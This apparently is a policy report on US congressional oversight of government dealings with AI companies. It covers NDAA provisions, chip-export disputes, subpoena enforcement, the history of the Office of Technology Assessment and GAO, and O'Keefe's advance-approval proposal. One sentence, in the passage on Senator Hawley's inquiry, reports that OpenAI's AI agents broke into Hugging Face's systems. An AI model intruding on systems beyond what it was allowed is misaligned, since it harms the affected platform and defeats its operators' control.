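The Senate Armed Services Committee calls this the 66th annual NDAA. Because Congress passes one every year, members try to add AI proposals that might never get a vote on their own. Presidents also find the NDAA hard to veto, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of the one for 2021.

One drawback is that few members get to debate any particular provision. The Senate committee wrote its bill almost entirely in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House allowed 320 floor amendments and finished with them in two days. In 2025, negotiators released that year's final text on 8 December and the House voted on it two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A member who objected to one AI section then had to accept it or vote against the whole defence bill.

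Private negotiations also give the executive and companies a chance to remove what they dislike. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a measure that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million. The 2026 chip bills came through such negotiations with few changes.

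The other drawback is imprecision. The NDAA for 2026 had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including one that required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress left important terms in that provision, such as "governance structures", undefined. Congress also set no minimum standard for performance. The Pentagon must assess only systems with at least 500 users, which could leave out a powerful model that a small unit uses for something dangerous.

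Congress may have been right not to set technical thresholds that would soon be out of date. The timetable is harder to defend. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess its main AI systems. On 5 June 2026, Trump gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in the newest models quickly. That deadline passed in early October, eight months before the framework is due.

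### What Congress learned without passing a law

Hegseth's letters to congressional committees about Anthropic left out the discussion of alternatives that Section 3252 requires. This gave the committees written evidence of a legal defect, but the statute does not let them stop an exclusion. Michael's memo, which contained the department's actual reasoning, became public because Anthropic sued.

The Congressional Research Service also wrote a report for members explaining the government's dispute with Anthropic. Such a report can save a member's staff weeks of work on the statutes and possible amendments. But the service works mostly from public documents and has no subpoena power, so it can't find out what officials said to each other before 27 February.

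In March, Banks also asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on a committee of senior officials that the 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to set up by 1 April. The committee has to prepare a policy for far more advanced AI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed by 30 June whether it existed. They don't find this alarming, because Congress never required the department to announce the committee. Banks's letter did not oblige Hegseth to answer.

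Congress tends to get information more reliably when a statute requires it. The 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, identify the weapon, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex. Members don't have to suspect anything or persuade a chair to investigate. If the Pentagon had been under a similar duty to report disputes with AI suppliers, members would have learned about the argument over Anthropic's contract while the two sides were still negotiating.

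Congress also has a right to information about export licences. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department must give it to the responsible committees if the chair or the senior minority member asks. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. They included 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The release was valuable and embarrassed an administration of Mast's own party, but the figures ran only to 11 May and were more than six months old when the public saw them.

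Companies are often easier to question than officials. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios. It concerned a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already published a technical report on the incident, so Hawley began with far more detail than the committees had about Anthropic's designation. To get internal messages that OpenAI would not hand over, he would need a subpoena from a committee. Because his inquiry was about the company's conduct, it would not necessarily reveal what the government had known or asked for.

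Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December about the company's compliance with export controls. He had resigned in November during a counter-intelligence scandal and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips. Nvidia may have made that promise because Huang was about to face public questions, though Congress was also about to require tracking by law.

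Huang can describe what Trump said to him, but only the White House has its internal messages. Five Democratic senators said the public deserved "to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". House Democrats also began investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had affected his decisions. As the minority party, they could request his records but not subpoena them.

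### How Congress enforces a subpoena

A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone. Senate committees usually need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. If the recipient refuses, Congress has three ways to respond.

1. Criminal contempt: the full House or Senate votes to refer the refusal to a federal prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges. A conviction can mean up to a year in jail.
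2. A civil lawsuit: the chamber asks a judge to order compliance.
3. Inherent contempt: the chamber detains the person itself. Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s.

Congress can get a court order enforcing a subpoena against a company within a year. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for documents on how the site screened for sex trafficking. He refused, so the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. An AI company would have less reason to resist for so long, especially if it had investors to reassure or was hoping for a favourable law.

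The executive may also try to stop a company that is willing to comply. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's requests for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to hand them over, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, citing national security. The D.C. Circuit twice declined to rule for either side and pressed them to negotiate. A department could bring a similar suit if a committee subpoenaed an AI company for classified details of how the military used its models.

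Officials themselves are much harder to compel. The president can claim executive privilege, a right to keep certain internal communications confidential, and the Justice Department has long said it will not prosecute an official who relies on such a claim. The statute that allows the Senate to sue to enforce its subpoenas excludes most cases against executive officials. The House has sued without a statute specifically authorizing it, but judges have disagreed over whether it may.

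The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified behind closed doors in June 2021, under an agreement reached after Trump left office. By then, the courts had still not settled whether the House could enforce the subpoena.

Congress therefore usually gets more from an administration by withholding something it wants, such as money or a vote on a nominee. Several sections of the Senate's NDAA withhold funds until the Pentagon submits a particular report. Congress doesn't need a judge to enforce this kind of condition, but both chambers have to agree to it, and the president usually has to sign the bill.

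### The election and what the new chairs promise

Democrats won both chambers in the election of 3 November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. In January they will take over every committee chair, which will give them most of the power to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey jokingly suggested that they would issue a great many.

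The Democrats in line to chair committees have announced many subjects for investigation, including the administration's decisions on chip exports, Nvidia's leadership, the White House's ties with industry, and whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. They also listed surveillance, including federal agencies' use of AI for it, which would bring up one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia.

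The new majorities can investigate without Republican votes, but they need those votes to change most laws. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join them on most bills. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and inform Congress. That could help Congress react faster, but a caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so it would depend on information from companies and agencies that might have something to hide.

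### Whether AI should have its own committee

The 2026 cases fell to many committees. The Armed Services committees oversee the Pentagon's contracts, the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee handle export controls, and the Judiciary and Intelligence committees are mainly responsible for surveillance. A company such as Anthropic can be in disputes with several departments at once, and no committee is responsible for all of those disputes.

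Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Under his plan, existing committees would keep working on urgent bills while the joint committee developed broader ones.

Some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees object that a new panel would complicate work they have already started. They also have an interest in protecting their committees' jurisdictions, and Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some were lobbying House leaders against a select committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee as of October. Van Hollen challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership and lost on 1 December, which probably weakens Van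 Hollen's proposal. Schumer has not said what he thinks of it.

The objection is partly self-interested, but it has some merit. A new committee needs time to get members, staff, security clearances and agreement on what it may investigate. It might also be able to hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. If existing chairs keep their jurisdictions, the Pentagon could have to answer the same questions from one more panel.

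Congress has tried a joint committee for a dangerous technology before. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write legislation, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee built up expertise and, unlike other committees, had a legal claim to the commission's information. Critics came to think it was too close to the agency and too keen on nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. For AI, the duty to inform seems more useful to copy than the joint committee itself, and Congress could require that existing committees be kept informed without creating a new one.

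### What slowed Congress down

Lack of technical knowledge explains little of the delay to the NDAA. The Senate committee had detailed rules on autonomous weapons on day 103. Members then spent the 177 days to 4 December fighting over Iran, voter identification and the size of the military budget. The chip bills are at least as technical, yet leaders agreed to include them about five weeks after newspapers first reported the Nvidia story. The bills' sponsors had drafts ready, both parties' House leaders supported adding them, and Trump himself had said China should not get the best chips.

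Knowledge probably had more effect on the quality of the rules. For example, a drafter who understood how the Pentagon deploys AI might have seen the problem with counting users. More staff with that knowledge could help, but they would still have had to wait for the Senate to start debating the bill.

Party loyalty better explains the weak questioning of the executive. Democrats had a motive to subpoena Hegseth and Michael, but only Republicans had the power, and using it would have meant a public fight with their own president during a war. Party loyalty did not stop Republicans from accepting Reed and Coons's text, though, and Mast was willing to publish awkward records.

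They will have both from January, and procedure may then become the main obstacle. If a committee subpoenaed an unwilling official that month and the case took as long as McGahn's, the official would testify in about March 2029, after Trump's term had ended.

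## Congress's technical staff since the Office of Technology Assessment

A committee that obtains a department's documents still needs someone who can tell whether the technical claims in them are true. Congress had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 to 1995. Most proposals to give Congress more technical expertise either bring OTA back or try to keep a replacement from being shut down as OTA was.

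### How OTA worked

Members of Congress wanted OTA partly because they could not check what the executive told them. Executive agencies proposed many of the new technology programmes and supplied the experts who testified for them. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

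A typical study went like this:

1. A committee chair asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's minority. OTA's director or its board could also start one.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. It had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party.
3. OTA's staff and contractors did the research with advice from outside experts and interest groups.
4. Outside reviewers checked the draft, and the committee received a report that compared the options without recommending one.

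The law required executive agencies to give OTA information on request and let its board issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the law also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities.

Congress capped OTA at 143 permanent employees from 1985, and OTA also hired many contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in its last full year. It produced roughly 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. The full assessments took 18 months on average, according to Graves and Schuman (2020) in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

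### The polygraph study

One OTA study helped Congress restrain the executive. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that let agencies require employees with access to classified information to take polygraph (lie detector) tests during leak investigations. The Pentagon also wanted to use the tests to screen staff. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, asked OTA whether polygraphs worked.

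In November 1983, OTA reported some evidence for using polygraph tests to investigate a specific crime, but very little for using them to screen employees. When few of the people tested are guilty, even a fairly accurate test will wrongly flag many innocent people. Congress had blocked the Pentagon's new rules until April 1984, and early that year the White House suspended the polygraph part of the directive. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors, and supporters of the ban cited OTA's findings.

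Many members and federal employees already disliked the directive, so OTA was not the only cause. But its study addressed the point in dispute and came out before the temporary block expired. The effect on private employers outlasted the effect on the executive. Congress exempted the government from the 1988 ban and let the Pentagon test polygraph screening on a limited number of people.

In 2025, 34 House members who support OTA wrote that its advice on Social Security computers had saved over $350 million, and that its work on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had led Congress to abolish that agency and save tens of billions. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) quotes their letter. It is hard to credit OTA alone with the second result, because falling oil prices were also making synthetic fuel less commercially viable.

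### Why Congress closed it

The most common complaint about OTA, from both friends and critics, was that it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA tried to help sooner with briefings, memos and testimony, and it could finish a study in months when the question was narrow, as it did with the polygraph study. In its early years, some critics had even complained that it produced too many short analyses.

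Republicans also resented OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. In 1984 it published a sceptical paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and disclosing sensitive information. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they defended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

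These complaints were not the main reason Congress closed OTA, according to Graves and Schuman. In 1995 Republicans controlled the House for the first time in 40 years, and Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted to eliminate a congressional agency before making deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA was small and had few defenders, because only committee chairs could request studies and the committees were losing money too. Heritage's witness called OTA's work good and useful but still wanted to abolish the agency. Some members tried to save a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Librarian of Congress, who feared for his own budget, helped defeat the plan.

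Congress stopped the money but never repealed the statute, so OTA still exists on paper.

### What Congress has now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over much of OTA's role. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people. The team has since grown to over 100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. They include engineers, data scientists and biologists. Besides assessing new technologies, they oversee federal research programmes and help GAO's auditors analyse data, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*.

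*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the testimony of GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or started since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as drug development and the environmental effects of generative AI. None of the 44 titles concerns how the executive deals with AI companies. GAO's auditors have examined some of these dealings in other reports. In 2023, for example, they told the Pentagon it needed department-wide guidance on buying AI.

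The Congressional Research Service (CRS) received $136.1 million for 2026. Any member of Congress can ask it a question, and its analysts can often reply within days, mostly by summarising existing research. In 1999 CRS broke up its science policy division and spread most of the analysts among other groups.

Committees and members' offices also hire their own staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), members' offices got about $1.5 billion for 2026, more than three times as much as the committees, which do most of the detailed work on bills and oversight. But much of the money for members' offices pays for local offices and answering constituents rather than policy expertise. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed increasing the allowance for representatives' offices by 5.9% and cutting funding for most House committees by 5.4%.

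In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices, surveyed senior aides about their access to nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch. Of those who answered, 81% called this access very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it. Fewer than 200 people answered, before GAO had its science team and long before ChatGPT. The survey is good evidence that aides felt a gap ten years ago, but weak evidence of how large it is today.

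The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that studies government, looked at the same problem for Congress in 2019. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that NAPA's researchers interviewed 127 people, but only 24 were current congressional staff and one was a sitting member. Some of the aides they approached said they were too busy to talk, so an office that gives them 200-page reports probably won't help them much.

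### Fellows and who pays them

Congress fills part of the gap with fellows, experts who work temporarily in its offices and whose pay usually comes from an outside organisation. TechCongress places technologists with members, and the Horizon Fellowship sends people who know emerging technologies to Congress and federal agencies.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports critics' complaint that such programmes too often have links with the technology industry. Politico reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society. No one has shown that the companies chose what the fellows worked on. But a fellow who hopes to work for one of these companies has a reason not to annoy it, whoever pays the stipend.

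In a dispute between the executive and an AI company, a fellow's conflict of interest could favor either side. A fellow with ties to Anthropic might be too ready to believe its account of a Pentagon exclusion, and one with ties to a competitor might see no problem with the exclusion. Disclosure would help, but Congress could also pay fellows itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on private money for staff it could afford to hire.

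Congress's other source of free advice is lobbyists. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, though Meta and Google also lobby on many issues other than AI.

### The fight over GAO's budget

GAO has spent two years defending its budget after finding that the Trump administration was unlawfully withholding money Congress had appropriated. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to cut GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that Democrats called the cut political retribution. GAO's head at the time, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to members, and Duffany wrote that GAO's technology assessments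 might end.

Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". But Brown testified that, by GAO's own figures, at least 95% of its resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law.

Congress finally gave GAO the same $811.9 million for 2026, but GAO still had to shrink because its costs were rising. Almost 200 people had left by March 2026, with particularly heavy losses in its internal IT group, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. Brown said that GAO might take longer to start new work. GAO also reported just over 640 instances of technical assistance in 2025, down from over 1,100 the year before, although it may have counted them differently.

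In May 2026 the House committee tried again to cut GAO's budget, voting 34 to 28 to give it $611.9 million for 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The bill would also stop GAO from suing over withheld money unless both chambers approved. Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November and left out the limit on lawsuits. Current funding runs out on 11 December.

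Dodaro retired in 2025, and Republicans are trying to confirm a permanent successor before they lose the Senate in January. The president nominates GAO's head from candidates that congressional leaders suggest, for a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove that person, which protects GAO from later presidents but makes the choice very important.

### Four designs

Reformers disagree about whether to build on GAO or start something new. The four main designs compare as follows.

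| Design | Cost per year | Speed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive OTA | $6 million to restart, perhaps $100 million for a full equivalent | About 18 months for a full study in the past | A board with equal numbers from each party |
| Write GAO's science team into law | $13.4 million | Short memos and briefings, with slower full assessments | The head of GAO |
| Congressional science adviser | Not specified | Monthly briefings and answers on request | The leaders of the majority in each chamber |
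| GAO's team plus a small new office | The cost of both | Quick studies from the new office | GAO and a new governing body |

Reviving OTA needs no new statute, only money and appointments to the board. In 2025, 34 House members wrote to ask for $6 million. At GAO's average staff cost of about $220,000 a person, that would pay for 27 people and leave nothing for other expenses. Zach Graves, one of OTA's leading advocates, thinks a full equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. NAPA decided against reviving OTA because it would be hard to re-establish and vulnerable to the same political attacks. An aide to Representative Mark Takano replied that it was not NAPA's job to decide what Congress could defend.

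The next two designs come from draft bills by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would establish GAO's science team in law for at least ten years. Any member of Congress could ask for the team's help, and the team could give classified briefings. GAO could also employ technical fellows itself for up to two years, which would remove the worry about outside funders. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the bill.

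The Tech FUTURES draft is weakest on funding. Its $13.4 million would cover about 60 people at GAO's average cost per employee, well below the team's present size. The commission's summary describes this sum as an appropriation, but the draft only authorises Congress to provide it in a later spending bill. GAO's critics in the House could therefore vote for the new law and still cut the team. NAPA's interviewees doubted whether an agency with an "audit culture" was suited to looking ahead, although NAPA itself thought GAO could learn.

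The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a five-year term. The adviser would brief members, lend staff to committees and help them recruit experts. Executive agencies would have to hand over information on request unless another law prohibited it, though the draft provides no penalty for refusing.

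NAPA had wanted an eminent scientist for this job. Under the draft, party leaders would have to choose from six people already working for CRS or GAO's science team. Either chamber could remove the adviser by a simple resolution, so an adviser who embarrassed the president's party might not last long. The draft also allows unpaid volunteers and invites industry leaders to contribute to the monthly briefings, which could bring back the conflicts of interest that make people uneasy about fellows. (It is an early draft. One paragraph, read literally, orders party leaders to carry out the removal procedure within 90 days, when it evidently means the appointment.)

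Graves and Schuman prefer a mixed model. GAO's team would keep doing most assessments, especially of federal programmes, while a smaller successor to OTA would do faster work on emerging technologies. This would spare the new office GAO's bureaucracy and give Congress a second source of assessments if one came under attack. But this division is awkward for AI. The Pentagon's use of Claude is both a federal programme and an emerging technology, so both offices might claim it, or neither might. Opponents could also call the new office duplicative, as members called OTA in 1995.

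Writing GAO's team into law seems the best first step, because the team already exists and a law would make it harder to abolish quietly. The team would need more money than the draft offers.

### Parliamentary offices in Britain and Germany

Britain's Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) since 1989. It is best known for its four-page briefings. POST's advisers and visiting doctoral students write them after interviewing experts, and other experts review them before publication. Its board includes members of both chambers and outside scientists. Research councils, learned societies and charities pay for most of the students, so POST can host them without relying on technology companies.

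Short briefings suit busy legislators better than most of OTA's reports did, and a small office is easier to defend. But Parliament could not use a four-page summary of published research to check whether a minister had misdescribed a particular model. Most of the British state's expertise on frontier models is in the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and can pay more than normal civil service rules allow. Parliament's best-informed witnesses on how ministers were treating an AI company would therefore work for those ministers.

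Germany also kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer. The average OTA assessment took three times as long.

### Whether advice changes what legislators do

Advisory offices can count their reports much more easily than they can show that the reports changed anyone's decisions. GAO says the 2026 spending laws contained more than 30 provisions based on its findings. In one case, it recommended that Social Security share its full death records with the Treasury to stop payments to dead people. Congress allowed this for three years. The Treasury credited the data with catching, preventing or recovering $109 million in erroneous payments in the first year, and Congress then made the sharing permanent.

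These examples come from GAO, which was asking for money at the time. Committees also tend to request studies on subjects where they already plan to legislate, so some of the provisions might have passed anyway. But the death records case is fairly convincing because GAO identified the legal obstacle and Congress removed it.

Better evidence comes from outside Congress. In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. So information can change what politicians do, at least when the policy is cheap and nobody objects to it.

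Expert advice alone seldom leads Congress to check a president. GAO told Congress that the administration was unlawfully withholding money, an issue in which every member had a stake because it concerned Congress's own power. The president's budget director, Russ Vought, called GAO's findings "non-events with no consequence", and House Republicans voted to cut its funding. Most of them presumably understood what GAO had found, so better advice would not have given them a reason to oppose their own president.

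Advice therefore seems most useful to members who already want to act but don't know how. The new Democratic majorities will have many such members in January, at least on oversight of the administration. How much they use technical advice will be a better test of its value than the past two years were.

### What frontier AI requires

An office that advises on frontier AI would need to be able to test models. Its staff could buy access to released models like anyone else, but access to unreleased ones would require the companies' consent or a new law, and neither draft bill mentions it. The old ban on operating test facilities might also prevent a revived OTA from testing models itself, though Congress could fix that with a short amendment.

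Security clearances for Congress's technical staff would not be entirely new, since OTA wrote some classified reports. But the executive grants the clearances and controls much of the classified material, so a department in a dispute with Congress could delay both the clearances and access to the material.

Pay for Congress's technical experts has hardly kept up with the market. The Tech CONNECT draft would put the new adviser on the same federal pay level that Congress set for OTA's director in 1972, now worth a little over $200,000 a year. Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The Tech FUTURES draft would let GAO bypass civil service rules when it appoints experts but has no provision for paying them more. Congress may have to settle for people who know the field well but aren't at its forefront. Kosar thinks that would still be a real improvement. He is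 probably right for most oversight, because committees more often need someone who can spot a doubtful claim than someone who can build a model.

Speed is the hardest requirement to combine with careful review. The export controls on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days, and an average OTA assessment took about 30 times as long. An office could keep a few experts free to answer urgent questions, as long as it labelled those answers provisional, and publish longer studies separately.

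Advisers can investigate some urgent questions without a laboratory. For example, an adviser who understood how companies install AI models could have asked Anthropic and the Pentagon in an afternoon about the supposed power to shut Claude down. But the adviser would first have had to know that Michael's memo claimed this power existed.

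## Proposals for approval in advance and for faster review

Technical staff can only check claims they have heard about. To address this, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (May 2026) that Congress approve the riskiest government uses of AI one at a time, by statute, before they begin. Other reformers would leave the executive free to act but help Congress and the courts respond faster.

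### O'Keefe's approval rule

O'Keefe worries that AI will remove a check inside the government. A president depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse unlawful orders and may face prosecution if they obey them. The executive could build AI systems that always obey, and one such system might eventually do the work of a whole department. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later. The Senate already confirms department heads, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should also examine a system that does most of a department's work.

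The process would go like this:

1. Congress passes a law that names "Protected Use Cases", the government functions in which AI most threatens the constitutional order. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. The law bans AI in those functions unless a statute allows it.
3. The law exempts less dangerous kinds of AI, such as narrow systems built for a limited task. It also lets agencies develop and test any system.
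4. When an agency wants to deploy a system, the president sends Congress a detailed application. It describes the models, the safeguards and the test results, and lists who may use the system, for what purposes, and which later changes the agency may make.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress approves that one deployment in an ordinary bill, with whatever conditions it adds. The ban still applies to every other system.

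O'Keefe also wants Congress to write general rules, but he doubts they could cover every choice that goes into an AI system. AI companies train their models partly on broad principles of good character, which would be hard to define in a statute. He thinks members of Congress could judge a particular system as a whole, the way senators judge a nominee. But senators now often vote on nominees along party lines, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

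Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would companies that wilfully helped them. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not appropriated. That law is a discouraging model, because prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under it. The Justice Department would have to bring the cases, and Attorney General Bondi's TikTok letters show that it can promise companies it won't. Congress could also enforce the ban by barring evidence from unapproved systems, as it barred evidence from illegal wiretaps in 1968. Defendants would then have a reason to challenge such a system, but they could do so only if they knew about it.

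The proposal covers the government's use of AI but not its treatment of AI companies. It would probably have required a statute before the Pentagon could use Claude for domestic surveillance, so Anthropic would not have had to defend that limit alone in a contract negotiation. But Hegseth could still have excluded the company, and O'Keefe's list of candidates does not include autonomous weapons abroad.

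### A system that looks for crimes

O'Keefe's main example is a system for criminal investigation. It combines data that several agencies already hold, including purchased data, intelligence, footage from public cameras and forms such as mortgage applications. It then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. He assumes that the agencies collected all the data lawfully, so the danger comes from combining and searching it.

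Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. Suppose that one person in 50 has lied on a mortgage application. An administration that searched the files of 10,000 opposition donors, but not its own donors, would find about 200 genuine cases. A defendant could argue that prosecutors had singled him out for his politics, but courts rarely accept this defence. He would have to show that prosecutors had spared similar people, and the evidence would be in the government's own system.

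Under O'Keefe's rule, the Justice Department could build and test the system but would need a statute to use it on real cases. Congress could require the department to choose files at random or by fixed criteria, record every search, and have a person approve each warrant request. It could also make the approval lapse if the department breaks a condition, as O'Keefe suggests for particularly risky systems. A judge who saw only one prosecution at a time might never notice the pattern these conditions are meant to prevent.

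### Why the default matters

Congress once had an easier way to stop a particular executive decision. Many statutes let one or both chambers cancel it by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature. By one count, Congress put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to stay. But in December 1975 the House overruled that decision with a resolution that members passed without debate or a printed text. The Court's majority held that the House had in effect made law without the Senate's agreement or a chance for the president to veto it.

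Congress therefore normally has to pass a law to block an executive decision today, and the president has strong reason to veto it. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025) compares the votes needed to block an arms sale with those needed to approve one. The same numbers would apply to AI, assuming every member votes.

| Rule | Who needs the votes | Votes needed | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
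| Veto by one chamber, before 1983 | Opponents | A simple majority in either chamber | The action goes ahead |
| Disapproval by law | Opponents | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | The action goes ahead |
| Approval by law | Supporters | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate | The action cannot start |

Arms sales show how weak Congress's power of disapproval is. Members of Congress have introduced 274 resolutions against sales since 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act*, and none has blocked a sale. In 1986 the Senate voted 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62, against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the most controversial missiles from the sale. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

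O'Keefe's ban would make the president find the votes. It is compatible with *Chadha* because each approval would be an ordinary law. (His phrase "advice and consent" is only a comparison. The Constitution lets the Senate alone approve appointments and treaties, but Congress could not give it the same power over AI systems.)

Enacting the ban would itself take a presidential signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Even after their victory in November, the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. But they would have to override a veto only once, whereas under a disapproval rule they would have to do so for each deployment. They could also attach the ban to a bill the president needs, as Congress did in 2003.

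### The ban on Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research programme under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. It combined new tools for detecting and anticipating terrorist attacks (Belasco, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, 2003). The Senate adopted Ron Wyden's amendment against it on 23 January 2003, and both chambers passed a slightly modified version three weeks later (Congressional Research Service, *Privacy*).

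The spending law that contained it, *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, allowed research to continue if the administration sent Congress a detailed report within 90 days. Research could also continue if the president certified that the report was not practicable in that time and that stopping the research would endanger national security. No agency could deploy the programme, or any part of it, until Congress had specifically authorised and funded the deployment by law. Congress made exceptions for military operations abroad and for intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against foreigners. O'Keefe proposes something very close to this for AI.

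The main objection to requiring approval in advance was the same in 2003 as it is now. In *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program*, Rosenzweig (2003) agreed that Congress should approve such a programme before anyone used it. But he thought that requiring approval by default would let delay or a "determined minority" kill a useful tool before Congress had considered its merits. Roll Call's opinion article *Surveillance Program Tramples Rights* (2003) answered that supporters could always come back and show why a threat justified more.

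It takes fewer people to slow the Senate down than that answer implies. In May, Wyden (2003) announced that he would object to any unanimous consent request to take up a bill that might weaken the ban. A single opponent could use the same tactic against an approval.

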